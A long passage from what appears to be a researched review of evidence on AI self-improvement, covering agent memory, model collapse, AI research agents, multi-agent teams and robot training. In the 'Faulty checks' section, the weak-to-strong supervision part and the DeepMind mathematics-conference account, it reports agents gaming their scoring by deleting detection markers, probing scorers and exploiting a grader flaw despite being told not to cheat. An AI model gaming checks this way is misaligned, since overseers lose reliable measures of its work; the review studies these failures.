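These savings are more convincing than a benchmark score because Google measured them on its own systems, and they are worth a lot of money at Google's scale. But they add little acceleration. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 1% gain equals about a day and a half of growth. AlphaEvolve also improved the programs around Gemini, and people chose which programs it worked on. Novikov and others described the gains as moderate and said that the feedback into the next version of AlphaEvolve took months.

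### Memory and continual learning

An agent can most easily keep a skill, as step 2 requires, by writing notes. In 2025 Mirac Suzgun and others gave language models a "dynamic cheatsheet" where they could save useful methods for later problems. In one test, the models had to combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10% to 99% after it found a short program that solves such puzzles and kept reusing it. The gain was large and lasting, but the later puzzles were all of the same kind, so the model needed only one good note to solve them.

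A long set of notes is harder to maintain. Later in 2025, Qizheng Zhang and others studied an agent that rewrote all its notes after each task. After 60 tasks, the notes filled 18,282 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One rewrite then cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes. To prevent this, the researchers proposed adding and editing separate entries instead of rewriting everything.

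Agents can also build a memory without being told to. In one of the *Hyperagents* runs, the system wrote code to record its results and its explanations for them. After a change made one version accept 94% of research papers, the system recorded this as an over-correction and wrote stricter criteria for rejection into the next version. This kind of record-keeping probably accounts for some of the advantage that carried over to mathematics grading.

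Putting new knowledge into a model's weights also works, but with more side effects. Adam Zweiger and others at MIT (2025) trained a model to write its own study material from a passage and then update its weights on that material. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, answered without access to the text, rose from 32.7% to 47.0%. Training on the passage alone raised it to 33.5%. However, as the model learned more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

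Forgetting depends strongly on how many weights change. Jessy Lin and others at Meta (2025) taught a model new facts, then tested it on older general knowledge. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, and by 71% with a common method that trains a small set of added weights. When the researchers updated only the memory entries most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

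These experiments support a limited form of step 2. Agents can keep useful methods, and careful updates can preserve most of what a model knew before. But learning a set of facts or solving similar puzzles is far simpler than doing months of varied work. An agent doing that work would also have to decide what to remember and notice when old lessons no longer apply.

### Training on self-generated data

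Agents can produce unlimited training data, but a model trained only on its predecessor's raw output tends to get worse. This is called model collapse. Each model is trained on a limited sample, so rare cases drop out, and the next model cannot recover them.

Repeatedly fitting a bell curve shows the effect in a simple case. Suppose each model learns the curve's mean and spread from 100 examples, then generates 100 new examples for the next model. The standard way of fitting the curve slightly underestimates the spread, so the expected variance falls by 1% per generation. After 100 generations, it has fallen by about 63%.

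In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and others showed the problem in language models by repeatedly training a small model on text from the previous version. The text became less varied and eventually turned into nonsense. When they kept 10% of the original human text in every round, the model's quality fell much less.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and others (2024) found that collapse depends on throwing old data away. In their mathematical model, if each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the new data is added to the original data and everything generated since, the error never exceeds about 1.6 times its first-generation level. Their experiments with language models showed the same pattern.

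The other remedy is to keep only output that a verifier accepts, such as proofs that pass a proof checker. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a similar method that turns the failures of agents that operate computers into new practice tasks with checkable answers. *Grounded Scaling* argues that developers are running short of outside confirmation that text is true, not of text itself.

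A verifier that makes mistakes becomes less useful as problems get harder. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the model answers 10% of the problems correctly, about 68% of the accepted answers are right. If the model answers only 1% correctly, that share falls to about 16%, and training on the accepted answers would mostly teach errors. A verifier that works well on today's problems can therefore fail on the harder ones the next model needs to learn from.

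### How many rounds the gains lasted

The loops that edited scaffolds kept finding improvements for the longest time. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new best agent after round 56 of its 80 rounds on SWE-bench. In one *Hyperagents* run, the best agents found by round 66 came from rounds 55 to 64. The Mendel system stopped after 24 edits because it had used up its budget, and on Polyglot it had little room left to improve.

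Gains came earlier when agents could also change the weights. In *CoEvoBench*, the first version that a model tested usually accounted for about three quarters of the total gain. It was the largest single improvement in 25 of the 28 successful runs that Xiao and colleagues examined. In the longest run, the model tested 16 versions, and only two of the later ones improved on the best previous version. Both improvements came from revising the scaffold and then retraining the model to use it.

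Gains from training models on their own filtered output have also levelled off quickly. In 2023 Avi Singh and others at Google DeepMind had models generate solutions, kept the correct ones and trained the models on them. Mathematics scores rose for two or three rounds. On coding, most of the gain came in the first round, and a second round made the results worse, probably because there were too few distinct problems.

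Some early levelling off is unavoidable, because the first round fixes the most obvious faults and fixed benchmarks have a maximum score. The levelling off is still evidence against treating these loops as small intelligence explosions, because in most of these runs the next improvement took longer to arrive or never came.

### Faulty checks

All of these loops improve whatever their checks measure. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw the danger of this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in which a model's output showed tool use that had not happened. The scaffold added markers to the log whenever the model used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program classed the result as fabricated.

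One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by getting better at detecting and removing false tool use. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two edits because it had removed the markers that the scoring program needed to detect invented results. The model could still invent results. The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the scoring code from them. This kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

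Agents that don't cheat can also be misled by their own tests. In *CoEvoBench*, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max often chose between versions by testing them on the same tasks that their training data came from, so it could not tell a better agent from one that had memorized the answers. Astra tested its final candidates on a separate set of tasks before choosing. Xiao and colleagues also checked every run for cheating, including which files the agents opened and where their training data came from. Of the 75 systems built from the larger of two base models, 22 had an integrity problem.

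Researchers have tried to make these loops less dependent on fixed tests. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that agents inspect one another's code and combine compatible changes without running each candidate on tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes research agents that improve the rubrics and verifiers used to judge their work. This could extend self-improvement to fields without a ready-made check. But someone would still have to establish that the new check was better than the old one, because an agent that can rewrite its own check can also raise its score by making the check easier to pass.

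## Controlled tests of agents doing AI research

Step 4 is the claim that agents speed up AI research. Researchers can test it by giving agents and people the same job and comparing the results. The job can be writing code, running an experiment with a specified goal, choosing the next experiment, or choosing the problem. Each leaves more to decide than the one before, and the last two depend mostly on research taste. Chan and colleagues point out that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, so there is less evidence about agents' research taste than about their coding ability.

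### Writing code

A randomized trial is the most reliable way to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, because chance decides which tasks they do with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or prohibit AI. Because the developers had defined the tasks in advance, AI could not appear to raise output merely because work was split into smaller pieces.

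| Estimate | Effect of AI on the time tasks took |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The models tested are now long out of date. The developers in the trial also knew their large, demanding projects unusually well, so even in 2025 the slowdown was weak evidence about other kinds of programming.

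METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect, since both intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks AI probably saved more time than they suggest. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done by hand. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made these problems worse. Other developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

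The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

### Felt speed and measured speed

The first trial is still useful evidence about self-reports. Developers believed AI had cut their working time to 80% of what it would have been without AI, but their time had risen to 119%, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. With an error of that size, people could report a 1.5-fold speed-up when there was none, and a reported doubling of speed would mean a true speed-up of about 1.3-fold.

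Nobody knows whether the error is the same for newer tools or larger gains. In a later survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI increased the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Value also differs from speed, because AI lets people do work they would otherwise have skipped.

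Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which is too large for a 1.5-fold error to explain. But the trial is a good reason to treat that figure as a sign of substantial help rather than a measurement of it.

### Speeding up training code

Agents do best when someone else has set the goal and a program can check the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

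This is a large advance on one kind of work, but Anthropic warns against treating the 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The human figure also reflects at most one day's work, so it isn't a limit on what people could achieve.

Agents did much worse on code that people had already optimized. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In July 2026, METR (2026) reported on agents that started from the contest's 78th record, which had cut training time to under 86 seconds. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour.

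METR then worked out each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which human work achieves more than the agent for the same money. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. At $2,500 per 1%, even the best agents therefore gained only a little over 1% before people became better value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR ran the code again.

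The two tests are consistent if agents find standard improvements quickly but then run out of ideas. METR compares this to picking the apples within reach. AI companies have already optimized much of their code, so the speedrun is probably the better guide to how much agents working alone would help them. It doesn't measure what people and agents can do together, and more capable models have appeared since.

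### Weak models supervising strong ones

Speeding up code leaves an agent little choice about what to investigate. Anthropic gave agents more freedom in a project on weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a strong model learns from the labels. The aim is for the strong model to do as well as if all the labels had been correct. The measure is

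performance gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

where S is the strong model's score after learning from the weak labels, W is the weak model's score and C is the strong model's score after learning from correct labels. For example, if W is 60% and C is 80%, recovering half the gap means scoring 70%.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small Qwen models to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed their own hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. They recovered 97% of the gap within five days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

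The agents chose and designed the experiments, and some of their ideas worked even though the researchers had expected them to fail. People still chose the problem and the scoring, and gave each agent a rough research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and finished with a lower score.

The comparison with people favours the agents, which had far more working hours and were free to invent methods instead of tuning old ones. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly practising on the test. Some cheated by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to find out which answers were right.

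The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, which suggests that it wasn't just a trick for one test. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak.

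Methods transferred better in a follow-up, in which Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The methods Claude found also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had experimented on. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours correcting an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its corrections closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%.

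On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from human safety researchers closed 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not test and revise their methods, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. The best entries differed much less, with Claude's best method only 20% better than the best human proposal. Claude mostly refined known techniques, and on sycophancy, 98% of its proposals used the same published method.

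### Choosing the next step

To test research judgement more directly, Anthropic selected 129 moments from its researchers' work with Claude in early 2026. In each, the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and later corrected it. A model received only the work up to that point and proposed the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

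These moments favour the model because Anthropic picked ones where the researcher had chosen poorly. A second researcher might also have made a better choice in most of them. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% rates held in general, about two thirds of the researcher's decisions would have to be poor for Claude to win half of all comparisons. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a sign of progress, because every model faced the same moments.

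### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with experts on whole projects while keeping coding skill out of the result. Its eight tasks cover areas such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences. In each, a Researcher decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, and a Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each project is limited to 40 hours on one AI chip.

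The 24 human experts worked with the same Coder and budget, and at least two attempted each task. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They measured taste by how much computing a Researcher needs to reach a given score. A model that needs 20 hours to reach the score the expert reached in 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This is equivalent to matching the expert's final score after about 17 of the 40 hours. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

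The quality of the final result, measured against the expert's score, has doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no similar acceleration. Models have therefore recently improved mainly in how quickly they reach a good result, and less in how good their final results are.

The models also had weaknesses that may not show up in a score. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake a chance result for a real improvement.

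Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the submissions by originality and found none with a newly invented component. Most of the better ones combined existing methods. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so this isn't evidence that the models are less inventive than people on these tasks. But TasteVal has not shown that models can produce the kind of new idea that changes a field.

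Clear scoring also helped the agents. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data for checking progress, so the Researcher had to build its own measure of success. This roughly halved the multipliers of the two models they tested. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks were too few for the drop to be statistically significant. The experts could see the scoring when they did the tasks, so the lower figure probably underestimates how well the model would compare with people under the same conditions.

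Better taste could also matter for step 5, because it gets more progress out of a fixed stock of chips. Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to the growth model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which current AI had seemed to fall short of a self-sustaining loop. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, the loop would sustain itself over most of the plausible range for the value of better researchers. If a third of the money still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that taste improves as fast in large-scale research as on small tasks with quick feedback.

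### Open questions without a score

Much research has no score that an agent can use to measure its progress. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on such research using the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to produce a paper on each question. The researchers who had spent months on the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

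The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 (a rejection) and the other 1 (a strong rejection). They criticized the choice of experiments, the lack of a new contribution and the writing, though they found a few minor results interesting.

The agents' hypotheses resembled the human reviewers' own early ideas, but the agents tested promising ideas on small amounts of data and dropped them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of changing their approach, even though both had more than half of their token budget left.

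Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 and a different scaffold failed in similar ways. A clear score makes these decisions easier, so the results on weak-to-strong supervision and TasteVal may not carry over to research of this kind.

### Choosing the problem

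In all these tests, people chose the problem. To study this choice, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 and asked for proposals in four areas of AI. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers published in those areas in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in these papers only about 18% as often as the papers matched one another. Agents often identified problems that researchers went on to study, but rarely the specific approaches they used.

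A proposal that nobody else pursued might be better than those other researchers chose, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of taste. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so most were probably not good ideas that researchers had overlooked. The study included inexpensive models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and its results may underestimate the best models. But the much older Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than either, which suggests that matching human ideas is not closely related to general ability.

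Anthropic used a simpler test, TASTE, in which models identify which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. People agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing because there were only 92 comparisons.

Whether agents' poor choice of problems would hold back step 4 depends on how AI research advances. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what fails and fixing it, which agents can increasingly do. Wen and colleagues suggest that trying many different ideas might partly replace taste in choosing them. That worked on small models, where each training run took less than two hours. It would take far more computing power for ideas that a company can test only on its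 largest models, and each poor choice would leave less for better experiments.

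## Experiments with teams of agents

Some of the best results in automated research came from several agents working together, such as the nine in Anthropic's weak-to-strong supervision project. Step 8 is the claim that such teams can achieve what a single agent cannot, even if that agent gets as much computing power as the whole team.

### The argument from companies

Genewein and colleagues argue that a large group of AGI agents could surpass its individual members, just as a research institute can solve problems that span too many fields for any one scholar. They draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agency, in which an organization can have beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members.

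Suppose three managers want to launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable. One thinks it is both, another thinks it is only safe, and the third thinks it is only profitable. Two would vote against the launch. But if they vote on safety and profit separately, each passes two to one and the launch goes ahead. A group can therefore decide differently from most of its members, but the example doesn't show that it decides better.

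The case for better decisions rests on what a group can do with its numbers. Copies of an agent cost only computing power, share information quickly and could each specialize. A team of them could gain in three ways:

- Parallel attempts: if an agent solves a problem 30% of the time, eight independent attempts will include a correct answer 94% of the time. Someone still has to recognize which answer is correct.
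- Division of labour: members work on different parts at once, and each needs to fit only its own part into its context window.
- Mutual checking: members catch one another's errors, provided they don't all make the same ones.

Parallel attempts require no cooperation, so they are weak support for the comparison with a company.

### Work that splits up and work that does not

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and instructions. Teams in the main comparison had up to four agents. Members of independent teams never communicated, and a program joined their answers. Centralized teams had a coordinator, decentralized teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams combined the two.

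The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

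Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news, another the company's official filings and a third material on its operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before, and every kind of team did much worse than a single agent. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%. The small gains in the middle of the table could be chance, especially since the best of four designs will tend to look good by luck.

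### What coordination costs

One of the Minecraft tasks was to make a diorite wall. A single agent did it in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe took no time, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work needed doing. The team still spent tokens assigning the other jobs and reporting the results.

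Across all six sets of tasks, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralized team took 27.7. Kim and colleagues give an average budget of 4,800 tokens per attempt, which leaves the single agent about 670 tokens per turn and the team about 170. The number of turns roughly triples when the team doubles in size. The fitted curve predicts 157 turns for ten agents, which would leave about 30 tokens per turn, hardly enough for a sentence or two of reasoning.

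The study is inconsistent about whether the budgets were equal, because it also reports that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. If they did, their losses are more striking, and the extra computing may explain part of their gain on financial analysis.

### Stricter budgets

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. It limited the number of tokens each system could use for reasoning. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every limit except the lowest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

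Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that team members write after reading C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarizes. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of C, though, and real models overlook facts in long texts. It also doesn't apply if team members find documents that the single agent never reads. Both exceptions favour teams on large research jobs, where there is far more to read than one agent can handle well.

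A single agent that reasons for longer can achieve most of the gain from using a team. *Avalon-M1* (2026) compared an organization of eight agents with one agent made to work until it had produced as many tokens as the whole organization. On the 11 benchmarks where the organization beat an ordinary single agent, the longer run achieved about four fifths of the organization's gain. The paper concludes that the main benefits of such organizations are speed and performance on longer tasks.

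Speed matters here because Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence includes a time limit. A single agent that needs eight times as long may not be able to replace a team that works in parallel.

Teams also did badly at customer service, where the work comes as a single conversation. Kim and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested this rule in about 7,950 simulated conversations with airline, retail and telecom customers. In each team, one agent spoke to the customer, another operated the database and a third advised on company policy.

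On average, the team's success rate was 28 percentage points below the single agent's. In the two cases where the rule most clearly predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent in those cases while using 5.5 times as many tokens. This team's design was partly to blame, because the agent that planned the work never saw the descriptions of the database tools. The result is good evidence against the rule as a general guide, but weaker evidence against better-designed teams.

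### Larger teams

Dividing a job among agents can save time only if enough of its parts are independent. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this with one to five agents on coding projects of 20 parts each. By Amdahl's law, five agents could be at most 3.6 times as fast as one when 90% of the work can run in parallel, and 1.2 times as fast when 20% can.

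Most teams stayed below these limits. On the projects with the least parallel work, teams with assigned tasks were on average 1.13 times as fast as one agent and used 5.8 times as many tokens. Teams that chose their own tasks typically worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent. Their members overwrote one another's files and started work that depended on code that didn't exist yet. Their one advantage was that faster members could take over work from slow ones.

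Adding members also brings less new information than their number suggests. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied teams of up to 30 agents and calculated how many independent agents each was worth:

effective size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of agents and ρ is how strongly their answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. On hard arithmetic problems, the fitted ρ for debating copies of one small model was 0.57. At that ρ, a team's effective size can't exceed 1/0.57, or about 1.8, however many copies it has. Agents can agree because they are all correct, but here their errors were also strongly correlated, so a majority vote could correct few of them.

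The same experiments compared debate between agents with simple rechecking. Some agents saw their teammates' answers before revising their own, while others saw only their own earlier answer or irrelevant answers to other problems. Rechecking alone raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and accuracy with debate was within three points of accuracy with rechecking. Most of the apparent benefit of debate therefore came from rechecking, which a single agent can do on its own.

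No single team size is best for all tasks. In Kim and colleagues' tests of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro improved little beyond five. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested teams of one to seven on research tasks. Larger teams usually did better, but in one case three agents beat five, and each increase in size raised the cost per task.

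### Copies and specialists

Genewein and colleagues observe that specialization in today's AI groups is often superficial, because the members are the same general model with different instructions. They think the gains often come from working in parallel rather than from specialization. The financial analysts fit this description, since they had identical skills and divided the sources among themselves.

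The best sign of real specialization comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and identical instructions to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents built their own tools and began to concentrate on particular kinds of flaw. As a group, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million, about a third as many per token.

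However, roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code that the separate agents had to search. Within the core code, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. The group's advantage may have come from its freedom to search elsewhere, which a single agent could also be given. Searching is also easy to divide among agents. Anthropic, for example, used about 950 agents to look for enzymes in DNA databases.

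Assigned roles made little difference on a project whose parts depended on one another. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build an online fantasy game in 12 hours, some with prescribed teams and some with a chief executive. All the games were poor. As groups of older models grew, a smaller share of their code changes made it into the finished program. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running Claude Sonnet 5 shared code extensively and still got most of their changes accepted.

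Copies also tend to make the same choices, as the agents in Anthropic's supervision project did without human direction. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their code branch the same name. This uniformity wastes parallel attempts and can lead all the agents to make the same bad decision.

The evidence on whether combining different models helps is mixed. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that it was the only change they tried that raised the limit on independent information. Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams of mixed models did 12.6 percentage points worse on web research than teams using only the stronger model. A weaker model may make different mistakes from the stronger one, but it also makes more of them.

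A cleaner test of specialization would be to let a team of agents work together for weeks and then swap their roles. If they performed much worse than before, they must have learned something specific to their original roles.

### A mathematics conference with faulty scoring

Sharing methods helps a team only if the team can tell good methods from bad ones. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in a simulated mathematics conference. The agents had to prove 71 statements, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved problems. They could post on a bulletin board, send private messages and read a shared library.

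An automatic grader decided which agents got credit. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the first accepted proof for a problem locked it permanently, so no other agent could earn credit for it. The system then copied the proof into the library for the other agents to study.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw that let it change the meaning of a problem's statement so that it became trivially true. The grader accepted the resulting "proof", although it proved nothing about the original problem. Within 27 minutes, agents had used the flaw to claim all 34 remaining problems.

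The trick spread mainly through the library, where agents looking for useful techniques found the worthless proofs, and later through messages. Agents had been told that cheating would earn no credit, but they could see that it did. Honest agents also lost out, because a cheat could claim a problem while they were still working on a long, real proof. Of all the agents, 9% cheated readily, 5% cheated after hesitating, and 62% never noticed the cheating.

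The other 24% objected. One agent warned others privately and stopped proving theorems until the organizers restored honest scoring. Another posted a public warning, filed a bug report and left. Others proposed repairs to the grader or asked the organizers to cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Nobody read the complaints during the run, and the agents could not challenge a proof or remove it from the library.

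By checking one another's work, the agents detected the fraud but did not correct it. The DeepMind researchers recommend giving groups of agents ways to settle disputes and impose gradually stronger penalties. They don't think repairing the grader is enough, because agents can keep looking for new flaws in it.

Faulty checks also misled self-improving agents, but a large team makes the problem worse. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of 100 agents finds it is 63%. A shared library then makes it available to all of them. The cheating recurred in separate runs, so it was not a single accident. But the experiment had no comparison runs without the library or without locking of problems, so it can't show how much each contributed. It does show that a team's score can nearly double, from 37 to 71, without the team proving anything more.

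### Comparisons with human organizations

No published experiment appears to compare a team of agents with a whole human organization on the same work. The closest evidence comes from small groups. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) used exercises from organizational psychology, such as ranking supplies for survival on the Moon, along with standard AI benchmarks. On the benchmarks, teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, whereas human teams reliably match their expert once they know who it is. The agents tended to compromise between expert and non-expert opinions, and larger teams compromised more. Compromising also limited the damage from a member instructed to sabotage the work.

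Groups of agents, like groups of people, also tend to discuss what every member already knows. Anthropic gave four agents the same facts favouring the wrong choice, and gave individual members the facts that pointed to the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

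These groups are far smaller than the tens of thousands of experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence. A more practical comparison would give a software company's department and a team of agents the same product to build, with the same budget and deadline, and have customers judge the results without knowing who made them. A single agent with the team's full computing budget should build the product too, because if the team beat the department but not the single agent, the model and the computing power would explain its success.

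## Experiments on training robots at scale

Step 6 is the claim that robot skill grows with data and carries over to new bodies and places. To test it, developers train robot foundation models on different amounts of data and count how many tasks each model completes on a real or simulated robot. These experiments measure physical skill, not whether physical training also helps general reasoning, which is step 7.

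### From a camera image to a movement

Most robot foundation models are vision-language-action models, which developers usually build from a language model that can already interpret images. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (Hong and Ren, 2026) describes how one of these models, OpenVLA, controls a robot arm.

1. OpenVLA receives a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the tray".
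2. Two vision networks divide the image into 256 patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers.
3. A smaller network converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words, and OpenVLA combines them with the instruction.
4. The language model generates seven tokens, one at a time, as it would when continuing a sentence.
5. A fixed procedure converts the tokens into seven numbers, which specify how the hand should move and turn and how far the gripper should open.
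6. The arm makes this small movement, the camera takes another image and the cycle repeats.

Newer models produce a longer sequence of movements at once. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi that starts with random numbers and refines them into a sequence of movements in five steps. World-action models also predict a video of what is about to happen. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one in simulation that generates 32 movements at a time. The robot carries out 24 of them before the model receives new images.

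Developers train these models mainly by imitation. The model receives a recorded image and predicts the movement that came next in the recording. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the predicted and recorded movements.

### Where the data come from

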